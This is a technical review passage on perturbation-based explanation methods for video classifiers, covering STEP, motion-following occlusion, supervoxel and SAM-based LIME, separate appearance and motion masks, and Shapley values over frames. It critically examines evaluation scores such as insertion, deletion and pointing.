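The ellipsoid term clearly helps R(2+1)D find the actor. For VGG16LSTM on actions, equal areas and plain Gaussian smoothing do slightly better. The timing results are weaker evidence. EP-3D often used up its allowed mask area on the first and last frames, and the smoothness term partly corrected this. But Li and colleagues don't report what share of each joined clip showed the action, so it is unclear how far 47 per cent is above guessing. A narrower Gaussian reached 46 per cent on R(2+1)D, one clip fewer.

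### Whether the evaluation scores can be trusted

The follow-up replaced VGG16LSTM with a ResNet50-LSTM, enlarged the test sets to 910 action clips and 500 object clips, and added 1,000 clips from 25 classes of Something-Something. STEP again had the best pointing scores, from 53.1 to 56.1 per cent on actions and from 8.4 to 9.4 per cent on objects.

Insertion and deletion scores ranked the attribution methods differently, and a random map could beat Grad-CAM on deletion. Li and colleagues argue that deleting scattered pixels acts like an adversarial attack. In one clip, removing a random 20 per cent lowered the class score more than removing the 20 per cent that Grad-CAM ranked highest, even though the randomly altered video was easier to recognise.

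They therefore propose a measure of how reliable a score is:

α = Σ w_p·w_q·ρ(p, q) / Σ w_p·w_q, summed over all pairs of clips p and q

The rank correlation ρ(p, q) is high when the score ranks the attribution methods in the same order on clips p and q. The weight w_p is the share of methods that beat a random map on clip p. Suppose we compare five methods on three clips with weights of 1, 0.6 and 1. If the correlations are 0.2 between clips 1 and 2, 0.9 between clips 1 and 3, and 0.1 between clips 2 and 3, then α = (0.12 + 0.90 + 0.06) / 2.2 = 0.49.

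By this measure, insertion was much more reliable than deletion, and the follow-up reports only insertion after that. But α does not always penalise a score for failing the comparison with random maps. If on every clip only one method in five beats the random map, all the weights are 0.2 and cancel out. α can also be high when a score ranks the methods consistently but wrongly, for instance because it always favours large smooth regions.

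That possibility matters for the insertion results. XRAI, one of the methods in the table, sums integrated gradients over supervoxels, which are superpixels that can span several frames.

| Method | Actions, R(2+1)D | Actions, LSTM | Objects, R(2+1)D | Objects, LSTM | Something-Something, R(2+1)D | Something-Something, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
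| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| XRAI | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| STEP | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

*Insertion scores with small patches as the unit; higher is better.*

STEP falls well behind Grad-CAM on Something-Something with R(2+1)D, although the classes in that dataset depend on movement. Grad-CAM produces only two distinct maps for this network's 16 frames, so its lead cannot come from precise timing. Li and colleagues infer that the 3D network relies on regions that continue through the clip. The score may also be higher for such regions because restoring the same place in every frame brings back an object's whole movement, while a mask concentrated on a few frames brings back only parts of it.

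A further test retrained R(2+1)D on only the highest-ranked pixels of each action clip. With 5 or 10 per cent of the pixels kept, STEP's regions gave clearly higher accuracy than those of the other methods. This shows that the regions contain enough information to learn the classes, but the original network may not have used that information.

### Occlusion that follows the motion

An experimenter can also occlude a video without any search. A moving object soon leaves the area covered by a fixed grey block, so Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2023), in *Visually explaining 3D-CNN predictions for video classification*, move the block. They place 16 by 16 pixel patches at points 8 pixels apart in the first frame and shift each one along the optical flow, an estimate of how every pixel moves between frames. Each patch becomes a tube through the clip. The program merges tubes that move in similar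 directions, blacks them out together and runs the network. This takes 196 runs for a 112 by 112 clip, or 784 with points 4 pixels apart.

A pixel's importance is the sum of the class scores from the runs in which it stayed visible, divided by the total number of runs. As printed, this formula gives the highest value to pixels that no tube covers, such as those of a person who enters late. Dividing by the number of runs in which the pixel was visible would correct this.

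Uchiyama and colleagues compared the methods on 3,783 UCF101 test videos. The pointing scores come from the annotated part of the dataset, and the times are for another 3D network, R3D.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing (%) | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.241 | 0.687 | 67.6 | 0.02 |
| Fixed blocks | 0.204 | 0.658 | 72.0 | 4.8 |
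| STEP | 0.147 | 0.597 | 69.2 | 18.7 |
| Moving tubes | 0.180 | 0.702 | 78.5 | 0.7 |

*Deletion, insertion and pointing are for R(2+1)D.*

The tubes are a good choice for locating a moving actor with little computation. The scores are weaker evidence about faithfulness. STEP has the best deletion score here and the worst insertion score, but in the follow-up by Li and colleagues it scored above Grad-CAM on insertion for the same type of network. The two studies trained their networks separately and used different sets of classes, so STEP's rank evidently depends on the set-up. An approximation that replaces most of the runs with gradients cut the time for the tubes to 0.4 seconds but lowered the insertion score to 0.624.

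### Supervoxels and tracked objects

In *REVEX*, Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024) object that flow-based tubes fail when the camera cuts and cannot represent objects absent from the first frame. Each tube also lasts for the whole clip, so all its frames get the same importance. *REVEX* instead divides the clip into supervoxels or blocks of limited duration, blurs some of them and records the class score.

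They tested three networks, including the video transformer TimeSformer, on 30 correctly classified videos from each of three datasets. The table gives the results for TimeSformer. Video LIME and Video RISE work like their image versions, and Kernel-SHAP changes how LIME's linear model weights the samples.

| Method | What each run blurs | Runs per clip | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
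| Video LIME | about half of some 200 supervoxels | 1,000 | 0.195 | 0.812 |
| Video RISE | about half of 196 blocks | 1,000 | 0.228 | 0.754 |
| Video Kernel-SHAP | a varying number of supervoxels | 1,000 | 0.274 | 0.740 |
| Leave one out | one supervoxel | about 200 | 0.328 | 0.718 |
| Sliding block | one block position | 1,183 | 0.379 | 0.639 |
| Keep only one | all supervoxels but one | about 200 | 0.502 | 0.592 |

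Blurring several supervoxels at once works better than blurring one, which fits the earlier point that a single occlusion misses evidence in two places. Keeping only one supervoxel does worst, probably because almost none of the original video remains. The moving tubes of Uchiyama and colleagues scored 0.489 and 0.658 on this network. That comparison favours the other methods, because they use the same kind of blur as the two scores, while the tube method blacks pixels out. The study did not include STEP.

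The best-scoring method changes under "average drop", which measures how far the class score falls when the least relevant parts are perturbed most. On TimeSformer, the score fell by 0.8 per cent with Video RISE and 11.2 per cent with Video LIME. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suspect that maps score better on this measure when they leave more of the clip unperturbed. They also show a cricket clip in which several methods mark the wicket instead of the bowler. This counts as a miss in the pointing game, like marking the tap for "sink".

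Supervoxels may not follow the outlines of objects. In *Here comes the SAM*, Paiva, Teixeira and Teichrieb therefore replaced them with objects tracked by SAM 2, a segmentation network, and kept the LIME procedure. Each run blacks out about half of the segments, but they do not report the number of runs. On 30 clips from Kinetics-400, tracked objects gave a worse deletion score for all three networks (0.54 against 0.48 for TimeSformer) and an equal or slightly worse insertion score (0.75 against 0.76).

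For a tap-dancing clip, the supervoxels marked the dancer's shoes and SAM 2 marked the whole dancer. Paiva and colleagues consider the whole dancer more faithful to the network, but their scores don't support this. Once the program treats the dancer as one segment, it can't select the shoes alone, even if they would have been enough. Tracking also often took several hours to segment a 300-frame video, and the segments broke up when the camera moved quickly.

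### Appearance or timing

All these methods give each part of the clip one number, which can't show what kind of evidence that part supplied. If a volume marks a hand turning a key in frames 6 to 9, a network might have recognised the action from either the hand's shape on the key or the turning movement. The scores in the table are invented.

| Edit | Network that uses the shape | Network that uses the movement |
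|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Blur everything outside the volume | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Blur the volume | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Repeat the hand from frame 6 inside the volume | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Keeping or blurring the volume gives the same scores for both networks, so they could have identical masks. Only the last edit, which stops the movement but keeps a picture of the hand, gives them different scores. Vasu and colleagues, who use STEP as a baseline, likewise object that a single mask mixes spatial and temporal evidence.

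The volume's start and end times are also ambiguous. It may start at frame 6 because the turning starts there, or because the hand hid the key until then. Blur also adds a bias, because a strongly blurred person walking across the picture is still a moving blob. If the network relies on coarse movement, its score may not drop, and the mask will then mark the region as unimportant.

### Video-language models

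*Video-KTR* (2026) uses fixed edits to separate these kinds of evidence in video-language models, which answer questions about a clip in text. It masks the video and measures how far each answer token's raw score shifts, to find the tokens that depend on what the video shows. It then repeats the measurement with the frames shuffled, to find those that depend on the order of events. Reinforcement learning trains the model only on the tokens marked as important by either test or by high uncertainty. Because the edits apply to the whole video, they show which tokens depend on order but not which region or moment supplied the evidence.

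*CircuitProbe* (2025) intervenes inside the model by blocking the answer position from receiving information directly from chosen video tokens, in one range of layers at a time. In LLaVA-NeXT models, blocking context tokens did the most harm in the early-to-middle layers, while blocking object tokens became relatively more harmful in the middle-to-late layers. The paper concludes that the model first builds a general picture of the scene and then adds details of the object. However, as with the patch representations in *DD-CAM*, blocking a token in a later layer is not the same as removing a patch of video.

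Methods that sample masks could find the missing locations, because they need only a score for each altered clip. Paiva and colleagues plan to try their method on vision-language models. They could use the score that Xing and colleagues built from the answer's image-dependent tokens, though running a large model 1,000 times per clip would take a lot of compute.

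## Separate masks for where and when

Vasu and colleagues learn two masks, one for regions of the image and one for moments in the video, to separate evidence from appearance and evidence from movement. Their example is a kitchen robot whose classifier correctly predicts "put down plate". The classifier may have recognised the plate and inferred the action from it, in which case a flat lid could mislead it. Or it may have recognised the downward movement, in which case it could be misled when some other object is lowered.

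Earlier methods made this separation without learning masks. *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions* (2019) turns each frame into a motionless clip, computes which pixels matter there, and downweights those pixels in the map for the real clip. The remaining values should be due to motion. A follow-up, *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* (2020), argues that the split cannot be accurate because some of these values are negative.

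### Two edits to an eight-frame clip

In both of Vasu and colleagues' masks, a value of 1 means kept. The appearance mask has a value for every pixel of every frame, and the program uses that value to mix the pixel with a blurred copy. The blur has a nominal standard deviation of 20 pixels, but the program cuts the filter off at a width of 31 pixels, which reduces the effective standard deviation to about 8.6.

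The motion mask has one value per frame. The program keeps each frame whose value is above 0.5 and replaces each of the rest with a copy of the nearest kept frame. It copies frames after blurring them, so a copy has the same sharp and blurred regions as its source.

For a clip that the network labels "pour water", the motion mask keeps the fourth and seventh of eight frames, in which a hand works the tap above a pot. The network then receives frames

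4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 7, 7, 7

Mänttäri and colleagues' freeze rule would turn the same choice into 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 7, 7. The new rule can drop any frame, including the first.

This replacement removes movement within each block of copies but not between blocks, although Vasu and colleagues write that it reduces temporal dynamics "to exactly zero". If a cup moves 10 centimetres to the right per frame, it now stands at 40 centimetres for five frames and then at 70 for three, so its direction is still visible. Only a mask that keeps a single frame removes all movement. Like freezing, dropping a frame also removes its picture, so the motion mask may keep a frame for what it shows rather than for how things move in it.

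To find the nearest kept frame, the program gives each candidate at a distance of d frames a weight proportional to

m·exp(−d²/8)

where m is the candidate's mask value, and copies the candidate with the highest weight. This picks the nearest kept frame when all mask values are close to 0 or 1. With intermediate values it may not. If frame 4 has the value 1 and frame 2 has the value 0.4, frame 1 becomes a copy of frame 2, which is itself a dropped frame.

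The rule also behaves oddly when the mask keeps no frames, because most of the movement survives. If all eight values are equal and below 0.5, each frame copies its immediate neighbour, and the network receives a sequence of frames like 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. The search starts in this state, with every value at 0.27.

### Gradients through an on-off choice

Raising a frame's mask value from 0.3 to 0.4 leaves the frame dropped and the class scores unchanged, so the true derivative is zero. The reversal operator had the same problem. Vasu and colleagues get round it with the straight-through estimator. When the program runs the network, it uses the hard on-off value. When it computes derivatives, it pretends that the hard value was the soft one:

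gate = hard(m) − stop(m) + m

Here stop(m) has the value m but a derivative of zero. For m = 0.4 the gate is 0 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0, so the frame is dropped. The gate's derivative with respect to m is still 1. If fading the original frame back in would lower the loss, m rises, and the frame returns once m passes 0.5. The program uses the same method to choose which frame to copy.

*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and calls the estimator "clearly" biased. The estimator has the right sign for a single layer of units, but not necessarily through several layers. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) nevertheless finds that such gradients work well in practice for choosing one option among many.

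Vasu and colleagues prove that the copied frame differs from the blend assumed in the gradient calculation by at most (1 − Δ)·δ, where Δ is the gap between the two highest weights and δ is the largest difference between the copied frame and any other candidate. They write that the gap approaches 1 as the search sharpens the mask, which would remove the error, but they also write in their appendix that sharpening need not have this effect. In the "pour water" clip, frame 5 is one step from frame 4 and two steps from frame 7. Even with a perfectly sharp mask, the weights are 0.59 and 0.41, and the gap is only 0.19. The network never receives a ghost image, but the gradients are still computed as if frame 5 were a blend of the two.

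### The loss

On the two kitchen datasets, the networks give separate probabilities for a verb and a noun. The search minimises

L = −log P(noun) − log P(verb) + λ_A·area of appearance mask + λ_M·area of motion mask + λ_S·smoothness + λ_D·separation

The first two terms make this a preservation game. The logarithm keeps the gradient large while the probabilities are still low, as they usually are when the masks are nearly empty. The smoothness term is STEP's penalty on small neighbourhoods of space and time.

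The area terms sort the mask values and compare them with a template of zeros and ones, as extremal perturbations do, but they penalise only values above the template. The budget is therefore an upper limit. With a budget of four frames out of eight, a mask that keeps five has a loss of 1/8 under both versions. A mask that keeps two has a loss of 2/8 under the old version and zero under the new one.

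The masks ended up smaller than their budgets. On EPIC-Kitchens-55, they kept 10.3 per cent of the pixels, against a budget of 20 per cent, and 24.5 per cent of the frames, against a budget of 50 per cent. Vasu and colleagues describe the appearance masks as about five times smaller than the budget on both kitchen datasets, but with the budgets they list, the factor is about 2 on EPIC and 4 on EGTEA.

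The mask's final size also depends on when the search stops. On 20 EGTEA clips, increasing the search from 250 to 750 steps raised motion insertion from 0.649 to 0.769 and motion deletion from 0.212 to 0.309. Vasu and colleagues note that longer searches make the masks more sufficient. They use 500 steps, so a small mask is not necessarily the least evidence the network needs.

The separation term is the average of M_a·(1 − M_m), where M_a is the appearance mask and M_m is the motion mask. It penalises sharp regions in dropped frames, which never reach the network. Despite its name, the term makes the two masks agree on which frames matter. The search can reduce it by removing pixels from the appearance mask or by keeping more frames.

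Something-Something has no separate nouns and verbs, because a class such as "pushing something from left to right" is a single label. The search then uses one class probability and adds a term that ties the motion mask to optical flow:

1 − cos(M_m, flow)

The cosine is 1 when the mask values are proportional to the movement in each frame. If a clip moves steadily through all eight frames, the term is 0 when the mask keeps every frame and 0.5 when it keeps only two. The term therefore favours long masks as well as masks on moving frames.

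### The comparison with STEP and extremal perturbations

Vasu and colleagues ran their tests on 9,385 clips from EPIC-Kitchens-55 and 400 from EGTEA Gaze+, both collections of first-person kitchen videos, and on 200 clips from Something-Something. They explained the decisions of two networks, TimeSformer and TSM. TSM is an image network that passes some features between neighbouring frames. STEP and extremal perturbations have no motion mask, so the researchers also tested versions with one added.

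The two masks are scored separately. The appearance scores measure how the noun's probability changes as pixels become sharp or blurred, and the motion scores measure how the verb's probability changes as the program restores frames or replaces them with copies. On Something-Something, both sets of scores use the class probability instead.

| Dataset and method | Appearance deletion | Motion deletion | Appearance insertion | Motion insertion | Pixels kept (%) | Frames kept (%) |
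|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, extremal + motion mask | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 50.0 | 61.5 |
| EPIC, STEP + motion mask | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 70.2 | 89.8 |
| EPIC, separate masks | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 10.3 | 24.5 |
| EGTEA, extremal + motion mask | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 50.5 | 61.6 |
| EGTEA, STEP + motion mask | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 60.6 | 81.8 |
| EGTEA, separate masks | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 12.4 | 37.9 |
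| Something-Something, extremal + motion mask | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 52.0 | 64.4 |
| Something-Something, STEP + motion mask | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 79.3 | 86.7 |
| Something-Something, separate masks | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 22.8 | 22.1 |

*Results for TSM. Lower is better for deletion, higher for insertion.*

The separate masks have the lowest motion deletion scores throughout, and the differences are statistically significant in paired tests. On Something-Something, extremal perturbations with a motion mask have better appearance deletion scores than the separate masks, also by a statistically significant margin. For TimeSformer, the separate masks have the lowest deletion scores on all three datasets.

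They score worse than STEP with a motion mask on all six insertion scores in the table. Vasu and colleagues attribute this to insertion scores being biased towards large masks. That explanation is reasonable for EPIC and EGTEA, because the small masks still preserve nearly every prediction, as the next table shows. Its first pair of columns gives the share of clips in which the kept part preserves the network's first answer. The second pair gives the share in which removing the kept part changes that answer.

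| Dataset and method | Preserved, appearance (%) | Preserved, motion (%) | Changed, appearance (%) | Changed, motion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, extremal + motion mask | 54 | 33 | 57 | 20 |
| EPIC, STEP + motion mask | 89 | 65 | 87 | 21 |
| EPIC, separate masks | 97 | 98 | 44 | 62 |
| EGTEA, extremal + motion mask | 87 | 87 | 14 | 11 |
| EGTEA, STEP + motion mask | 97 | 96 | 43 | 12 |
| EGTEA, separate masks | 99 | 99 | 25 | 82 |
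| Something-Something, extremal + motion mask | 53 | 55 | 40 | 47 |
| Something-Something, STEP + motion mask | 93 | 93 | 66 | 61 |
| Something-Something, separate masks | 93 | 13 | 60 | 62 |

*Results for TSM; higher is better.*

Vasu and colleagues conclude that their method has the highest score for changed answers on both appearance and motion. Their results support this for motion with TSM, but STEP with a motion mask scores higher on appearance for all three datasets, though its masks are much larger, so removing them leaves less of the clip. With TimeSformer on Something-Something, the separate masks also come last on motion, at 42 per cent against 46 and 48.

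### Why so few predictions survive on Something-Something

On Something-Something, the frames that the motion mask keeps preserve TSM's prediction in only 13 per cent of clips. Vasu and colleagues attribute this to the mask keeping too few frames for this dataset, 22 per cent. But the one-sided area loss allowed the search to keep up to 60 per cent, and the search was mainly meant to preserve the class probability.

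The listed weights suggest that the search often stopped short of the best mask. Keeping every pixel and frame would add only about 0.19 in area and smoothness penalties, so a clip with steady movement and a class probability of 0.9 would have a total loss of about 0.30. If a mask makes another class more probable than the original, the original class has a probability of at most 0.5, and its log term alone adds at least 0.69 to the loss. For a clip like this, such a mask therefore has a higher loss than leaving the clip unedited.

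Another method finds small sets of frames that are sufficient for TimeSformer on the same dataset. Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, repeatedly drops the frame whose absence hurts the class probability least. The program then restores frames, last dropped first, until the probability is within a set margin of the original, and fills the gaps with copies of the closest earlier kept frame. With a margin of 10 per cent, TimeSformer needed an average of 2.8 of its 8 frames, and its accuracy stayed at 0.48. (Some rows in the preprint's tables duplicate each other, apparently by mistake, but not the row with these figures.)

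Vasu and colleagues' masks for TimeSformer keep about 2.1 frames and preserve 41 per cent of predictions. The comparison with Wijayasingha is uneven, because Wijayasingha leaves the kept frames sharp and counts success as recovering the probability, which the procedure adds frames to achieve. Wijayasingha's results do show that about three frames are often enough, which makes it less likely that the clips need many more.

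### Whether the motion score favours the method

The motion scores use the same frame replacement as the search, which gives the method an advantage. *Believe The HiPe*, a 2021 paper on another perturbation method, explains that its method was expected to lead on insertion because it makes maps by editing the input much as the score does. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (Brunke, Agrawal and George, 2021) found that even an arguably neutral fill affects both the maps and their evaluation.

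Another problem with the procedure on video is that Vasu and colleagues start the motion scores from the clip that the appearance mask has already blurred. The separation term clears the appearance mask from dropped frames, so those frames are blurred almost everywhere. Deleting the kept frames then fills the clip with copies of blurred ones. In the "pour water" clip, the appearance mask marks regions in only three frames, and the motion mask keeps two of them. Deleting those two leaves only one frame with any sharp regions. The baselines keep at least half of all pixels, so sharp frames usually remain to be copied.

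A low motion deletion score for the separate masks can therefore come from losing the picture as much as from losing the movement. On EPIC, removing an average of two frames in eight with the separate masks changes the predicted verb in 62 per cent of clips, while removing about five with extremal perturbations and a motion mask changes it in only 20 per cent. The two frames may be that much more important, but the blur probably accounts for part of the difference.

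An ablation on EGTEA fits this reading. Vasu and colleagues added the parts of their method to STEP one at a time, and motion deletion fell from 0.48 to 0.08 when they added the separation term. They count this as a large gain in faithfulness. To measure how much of the gain remains, a test could freeze frames of the unblurred clip, using the same number of frames for every method and randomly chosen frames for comparison.

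A different fill would also help, though copying frames has advantages. Wijayasingha measured how much several fills shift a network's class probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The values below are in units of 0.0001.

| Fill for a missing frame | UCF101, MC3-18 network | Something-Something, V-JEPA 2 network |
|---|---|---|
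| Closest earlier kept frame | 3.6 | 107.6 |
| Later kept frame | 3.7 | 116.3 |
| Interpolation between frames | 4.2 | 143.6 |
| Mean of the kept frames | 10.9 | 187.4 |
| Zeros | 10.6 | 189.7 |

Copying disturbs the networks least, but the disturbance is about 30 times larger on Something-Something, where the classes depend more on movement. The networks also differ between datasets, so the dataset may not explain the whole difference. A small disturbance is also hard to interpret, because a fill can produce one by leaving the evidence in place.

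*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that, for text classifiers, edited inputs unlike the training data make both explanations and their scores depend on arbitrary factors such as the random seed. It proposes including edited inputs in training, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. A video network could likewise train on clips with repeated frames, but the masks would then explain the retrained network, not the original.

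### Whether the masks separate appearance from motion

The noun's and verb's probabilities are computed from the same altered clip, so each sends gradients to both the appearance mask and the motion mask. The loss therefore does not enforce the division Vasu and colleagues describe, in which the noun's probability supervises the appearance mask and the verb's supervises the motion mask.

Vasu and colleagues measured these gradients at the end of the search on 200 EGTEA clips. For the appearance mask, they divided the size of the verb's gradient by the size of the noun's, and for the motion mask they did the reverse. A ratio of 0 would mean complete separation. The medians were 0.85 for the appearance mask and 1.23 for the motion mask, so in a typical clip the noun's gradient on the motion mask was slightly larger than the verb's. They accept that the gradients do not separate cleanly and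 propose blocking the unwanted ones in future work.

The end of the search is a poor place to measure this, though, because the gradients on a mask value must cancel out where the search settles. If the penalties are small there, the noun's and verb's gradients are about equal in size, whatever happened earlier. For the motion mask, the average sizes are 0.65 for the verb and 0.32 for the noun, which is the opposite of what the median suggests. The measurement shows that both outputs shape both masks, but ratios from the early steps would be better evidence of which output determined the choice of frames.

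A more direct test replaced the two probabilities with one blended measure of confidence. On 50 EGTEA clips, deletion scores worsened from 0.234 to 0.285 for motion and from 0.128 to 0.152 for appearance. The share of clips in which removing the selected frames changed the answer fell from 65.6 to 61.6 per cent. The noun and verb outputs help, but the masks score almost as well without them, so most of the performance comes from the two kinds of edit and the penalties.

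On Something-Something, optical flow replaces the noun and verb. Vasu and colleagues ran the search with and without optical flow on 50 clips, and the results are hard to reconcile with the main comparison.

| Motion mask for TSM | Main comparison, 200 clips | With flow, 50 clips | Without flow, 50 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames kept (%) | 22.1 | 67.1 | 37.7 |
| Insertion | 0.25 | 0.334 | 0.186 |
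| Deletion | 0.11 | 0.152 | 0.096 |
| Predictions preserved (%) | 13 | 46.5 | 17.5 |

The main comparison should match the run with flow, but it looks more like the run without it. A different sample of clips is unlikely to explain a threefold difference in mask size, so the two experiments probably used different settings or counted frames differently. The 13 per cent and 22.1 per cent figures are both uncertain until someone reruns the experiments.

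The correlation between mask and movement was 0.37 with the flow term and −0.21 without it. When the search used only the class probability, it tended to keep frames with less movement, so the link to motion comes from the added term. A still frame at the end of a push can be good evidence of what happened, so keeping it is not an error, but "motion mask" is a misleading name for a mask that keeps still frames.

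The weight of the separation term matters even more. When Vasu and colleagues lowered it from 38.9 to 1 on 20 Something-Something clips, motion deletion improved from 0.209 to 0.026, but insertion fell to 0.042 and the kept frames preserved only 4 per cent of predictions. They warn that a low deletion score alone is not evidence of a good explanation. This also applies to their main result on the dataset, where the deletion score is 0.11 but the kept frames preserve only 13 per cent of predictions. The EPIC and EGTEA results are stronger because the kept frames are nearly always enough to preserve the prediction.

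### The "wash" audit

Vasu and colleagues also used the motion masks to look for shortcuts. They grouped 200 EGTEA clips by the verb TSM predicted and looked for verbs with high confidence but very few kept frames.

| Verb | Average confidence | Average frames kept, of 8 | Number of clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash | 0.895 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Cut | 0.849 | 1.40 | 10 |
| Move around | 0.776 | 1.50 | 4 |
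| Close | 0.875 | 1.67 | 3 |

They suggest that the network recognises washing largely from static cues such as a sink or running water. This is plausible. If the network still confidently classifies a clip of one repeated frame as "wash", that frame is enough, though it may also use movement when available.

But an average of 0.80 over five clips means four kept frames in total, so the mask for at least one clip kept none. The network's input for such a clip depended on the mask values below the cut-off. If one value was far above the rest, almost every frame became a copy of the same picture. If the values were similar, each frame became a copy of its neighbour, and the washing movement largely remained. It is also unclear whether the confidence of 0.895 refers to the altered clips or the original ones.

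Vasu and colleagues say the mask does not establish a shortcut, and they treat the shortcut as a hypothesis to test. They propose freezing the whole clip on the frame with the most important appearance. If the hypothesis is right, confidence in "wash" should stay high, while confidence in a verb that depends on movement should fall. A second test would keep the appearance and change the path of the movement. Both tests are easy to run, and five clips are too few to draw a conclusion without them.

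### Cost, and a search without gradients

The method takes 11.7 seconds per clip for TSM on the kitchen datasets, about the same as STEP (11.4) and extremal perturbations (10.3). Processing eight clips together reduces this to roughly 2 seconds per clip. On Something-Something, a clip takes 18.1 seconds.

Exhaustive search would be practical for the motion mask alone, as it would for Mänttäri and colleagues' 16-frame clips, because eight frames have only 255 possible selections that keep at least one frame. On unblurred clips, this search would certainly find the smallest sufficient set of frames, without a straight-through estimator, a separation term or optical flow. Wijayasingha's step-by-step removal might miss the smallest set but scales better, taking 135 runs for a 16-frame clip instead of the 65,535 needed to try every selection. Learning the appearance mask still requires gradients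 because it has 1,024 cells per frame.

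## What a frame mask can and cannot establish

Trying every selection of frames guarantees finding the best mask for a given objective. But the deletion and preservation objectives can have different best masks for the same clip, so what a mask establishes about a network depends on which objective was used to find it.

### Necessary and sufficient frames

A set of frames is sufficient if the class score stays high when a fill replaces all the other frames. It is necessary if the score collapses when the fill replaces only the frames in the set.

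Suppose only frames 3 and 9 of a 16-frame clip show an event. One classifier gives a score of 0.9 if at least one of the two frames is visible and 0.1 if neither is. As with the photograph of two dogs, deletion has to remove both frames, while preservation keeps only one. The preservation mask might then mark frame 3 but not frame 9, although the classifier responds to both the same way.

Another classifier gives 0.9 only if both frames are visible. Deletion needs to remove only one frame, while preservation has to keep both, as with the violin and bow. The table gives the scores for three masks.

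| Frames in the mask | Either is enough: only these kept | Either is enough: these removed | Both needed: only these kept | Both needed: these removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 and 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| All 16 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The deletion game is suited to finding which frames must be removed to change the network's answer, and the preservation game to finding how few frames are enough to keep it. Neither mask alone identifies all the frames that can affect the score.

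Running both the deletion and preservation games on the same clip distinguishes the two classifiers. Either frame is enough for the network if deletion marks two frames and preservation marks one, whereas the network needs both if deletion marks one and preservation marks two. The hybrid objective, which uses one mask for both purposes, marks frames 3 and 9 for both classifiers, so it finds all the evidence but doesn't show whether the network needs one frame or both.

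The same table casts doubt on a common test of faithfulness, which counts how often removing the selected frames changes the network's answer. Vasu and colleagues use this test and consider it the more direct one because it should show whether a mask contains only the evidence. But a mask that covers all 16 frames passes, while a mask on frame 3 fails for the first classifier even though that frame is enough to produce the answer.

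### Averaging over subsets of frames

Price and Damen (2020), in *Play Fair*, measure a frame's effect in every possible combination with the others. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's reward among its members. With n frames, the value of frame i for class c is

φᵢ = Σ w(X′)·[f_c(X′ plus frame i) − f_c(X′)]

w(X′) = |X′|!·(n − |X′| − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every subset X′ of the other frames, kept in their original order. If we add the frames one at a time in random order, the weight w is the probability that exactly the frames in X′ come before frame i. The value is therefore the average rise in the score when we add frame i.

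The Shapley value is the only rule for assigning values to frames with all three of the following properties. First, the values of all the frames add up to the score of the whole clip minus the score for no frames, which Price and Damen set to the class's frequency in the training data. Second, two frames that always have the same effect get the same value. Third, if a frame raises one class's score at least as much as another class's, whichever other frames are present, its value for the first class is at least as high as for the second.

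In the example with frames 3 and 9, the score with no frames is 0.1, which leaves 0.8 to divide among the 16 frames. If either frame is enough, frame 3 adds 0.8 whenever it comes before frame 9, which happens in half of all orders, so its value is 0.4. If the classifier needs both, frame 3 adds 0.8 whenever it comes after frame 9, and its value is still 0.4. Frame 9 also gets 0.4 in both cases, and the other 14 frames get zero. Shapley values thus credit a frame that a preservation mask would leave out, but they don't distinguish frames that are each enough alone from frames that the classifier needs together.

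The two cases can be separated by measuring how frame 3's average contribution changes with the size of the subset. With s other frames present, frame 3 adds on average 0.8·(1 − s/15) if either frame is enough and 0.8·s/15 if both are needed. Price and Damen plotted this average for TRN, a network that compares frames in sequence, and found that it falls as the sequence gets longer. That would fit a network that finds the same evidence in several frames.

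However, their version of the network would produce a fall anyway. It averages the outputs of smaller networks that receive between one and eight frames drawn from the sequence. A frame that determines the class by itself has its full effect when it is alone but only 56 per cent of it when it is combined with seven others, because many of the draws leave it out.

An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of frames: 256 scores for 8 frames, 65,536 for 16 and more than 10¹⁴ for 49. Price and Damen reduced the last figure to about 49,000 by sampling. On 16-frame clips, sampling less than 19 per cent of the subsets gave values that correlated with the exact ones at 0.99. Price and Damen also saved time by computing each frame's features once and rerunning only the part of the network that combines them. This shortcut doesn't work for a 3D convolutional network, which mixes frames from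 its first layer.

### What frame values showed on Something-Something

Price and Damen sampled eight frames from each validation clip in Something-Something. On average, four of the eight lowered TRN's score for the correct class. Discarding the four frames with the lowest Shapley values raised accuracy by 20 per cent, compared with 8 per cent using Grad-CAM's ranking and 7 per cent using integrated gradients. Some of this gain is automatic, because the ranking uses the correct label to remove frames that push TRN towards wrong answers. But all three methods used the label, so the comparison between them still favours the Shapley values.

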